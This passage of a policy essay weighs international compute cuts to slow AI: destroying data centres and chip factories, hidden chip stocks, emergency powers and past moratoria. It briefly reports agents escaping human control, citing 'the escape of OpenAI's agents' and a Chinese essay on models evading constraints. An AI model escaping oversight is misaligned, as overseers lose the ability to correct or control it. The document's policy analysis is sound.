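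Inspectors who needed several days to discover cheating would then be too late. The cheater could also copy its best model to a safe place before its data centres were destroyed, or send troops to defend them. A third power, such as Europe, would add a further difficulty. If some of its data centres were within reach of only the United States and others within reach of only China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share.

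Forethought's strongest objection is that the victim of cheating might refuse to act. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear weapons would, under Plan A, also stop them from punishing a cheat. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 per cent. Both countries also have older chips in storage, but China holds only 8 per cent of those and the United States holds 80 per cent. If China punished American cheating and both countries lost their new data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

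Chip factories and robots could quickly replace the destroyed data centres, so the two countries would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

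Kokotajlo accepts that leaders might be too frightened of the consequences to act. He imagines a new American president restarting the race because safety research looks promising, while other governments are worried, but not enough to destroy everything. He argues that the world would still be better off than today because it would have had several years to study AI. That reply is reasonable if the extra compute produced much better safety research, but otherwise the world would face a faster explosion and would have gained little from waiting.

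There is also no clear rule for what should trigger the destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's chips but says little about how the two sides would decide what to allow.

A compute cut would avoid most of this problem if governments also stopped making AI chips. Forethought also leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories, alongside slow, supervised progress in software. Governments would struggle to destroy excess chips once they had built them.

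### Dismantling the chip industry

If a secret data centre were discovered and neither side still trusted the chip register, switching machines off would reassure no one, because a government can switch them on again within a day. The only remaining option would be to get rid of the hardware.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Plan A proposes destroying existing chips, chip factories and the machines inside them, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The participant expects a huge stock-market crash and expensive compensation, but no huge effects outside the AI industry. One of Plan A's writers imagines a harsher result, in which people have had to learn to live without computers.

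Another reader suggested a gentler version, in which governments would stop the production of chip-printing machines, shut down the existing ones, and let the chips already in use wear out. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, the world's stock would take about ten years to fall by 90 per cent. With software efficiency rising 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold in the first year. Waiting for chips to wear out would therefore fail unless governments also restricted research or switched most of the chips off.

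Destroying the chips at once would avoid that delay, but the scenario's writer objects that it would make any hidden stock more important. The writer's example is a stock of 100,000 chips. If they were H100s, they would be about half a per cent of what the United States and China have today, but they could be most of the AI compute left in the world after the destruction. The writer imagines a project running on these hidden chips in 2040, when talks about restarting AI safely have dragged on for years. The project has made its software 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

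Supporters reply that the hidden chips would wear out, but more efficient software could make up for the losses. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, about 11,000 would still work after ten years. With software 100 times as efficient, they could do the work of about 1.1 million of today's H100s, or roughly 5 per cent of the current American and Chinese total. With software ten times as efficient, the project would have hardly more effective compute than it started with. The hidden stock is therefore a danger over decades, but probably not an immediate one.

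Kokotajlo makes a related argument about secret projects in general. If a small hidden stock of chips could produce superintelligence in two years, we should expect the largest companies, which have far more chips, to do it within months. Fear of hidden chips is therefore a poor reason to leave all the visible ones running.

Dismantling the industry would be the most expensive of these measures and the hardest to reverse. If researchers solved alignment five years later, people might have to wait another decade for the chips needed to use the solution.

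### The warning signs in late 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks have become much more common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was about eight times that of the spring, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

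The use of open models matters most here, because a compute cut could not take those models away. But the British agency also said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are a reason to speed up repairs, but they are far less dangerous than the black ball in Bostrom's argument.

In November, an essay on AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

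The essay doesn't mean that policy has changed. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to become more interested in a deal if they see more incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, or if they conclude that they can't catch up with the United States. The essay makes the first route to a deal a little more likely. Governments should hope for signs like this, because shared fear is a better basis for an agreement than threats of sabotage.

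### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A lasting restriction could become dangerous. Whoever decides which chips may run would control a large part of the economy, and anyone exempt from the restriction would have even more power. If an army kept 5 per cent of the world's original compute while a 99 per cent cut left everyone else with about 1 per cent, the army would have about five times as much as everyone else combined.

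Carlsmith is particularly worried that international restraint tends to concentrate power. Making all companies and countries slow down requires someone with the power to enforce it, whereas one company can slow down by itself. He doubts that a world authority with a monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI.

Choussat and Khoja argue that mild intervention now would avoid the need for massive overreach later. This seems right for at least two of the dangers above. Publication rules and stronger defences could come before a dangerous model reaches home computers, and inspections could come before governments start planning air strikes. A government that waits for an emergency will use the quickest powers available, and those are seldom the easiest to give up.

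An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard, but it is weak if the people who hold the power can renew it. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

Renewal by a legislature works better, though not reliably. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but later extensions need 60 per cent, and none can last longer than three months.

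A rising majority requirement would suit a compute cut, since a long emergency should need more support than a short one. But a minority of 41 per cent could end the cut even if the danger from AI were real and growing, a drawback the requirement doesn't have when applied to surveillance powers. Governments could reduce that risk by having ordinary inspections replace the emergency powers when they lapse, so that a failed vote would not return every chip at once.

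Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could supervise a president's decisions about AI. Such a check would help within the United States, but other countries would have no reason to trust it.

Equal limits would give officials and armies less to gain from prolonging the emergency, because they would lose their own chips along with everyone else. Buterin's weekly permit is good at this because it can't make exceptions. However, the chips stay off until all three bodies sign, instead of restarting on a set date, so any one body could make a two-year cut permanent. If each body independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to restart, all three would agree only 51 per cent of the time.

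The signing rule could loosen after the agreed two years. One refusal could keep the chips off until then, but afterwards two signatures out of three could be enough to restart them. Engineers would have to build this change into the hardware from the start, because a component that can be reprogrammed later is easier to attack.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Past moratoria, or temporary bans, show that the planned length is a poor guide to the real one.

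| Moratorium | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some genetic engineering experiments, 1974 | Scientists would wait until they had assessed the risks | They agreed on safety rules after about seven months, and most of the work resumed |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year at first | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the others followed |
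| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | A review by 1990 | The ban is still in force, though a few countries hunt outside it |
| American nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | Presidents extended it, and it lasted more than 30 years |
| American funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | The government lifted it after three years and introduced a review process |

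The genetic engineering and virus moratoria ended in an orderly way because people used the time to write rules for what came next. The whaling ban has lasted largely because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority of the countries in the International Whaling Commission. The American nuclear test moratorium of 1992 had no such protection, but the United States had little need to test because it already had working weapons and other nuclear powers were stopping too.

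A compute cut would most resemble the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958. Each side could restart when it liked, and expected a large benefit from doing so. Countries outside the arrangement carried on, and France tested its first bomb in 1960. Soviet scientists kept designing weapons during the pause, and within two months of resuming tests, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb in history.

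That precedent makes an early collapse look more likely than a permanent ban, at least for a cut that relies on inspectors. Negotiators of such a cut should therefore make it harder for one government to leave, for example by requiring several months' notice, during which inspections continue. A cut that relies on Buterin's permit is more like the whaling ban, because a minority could keep the restriction in place for decades. In that case, negotiators should make it harder for one body to prevent a restart.
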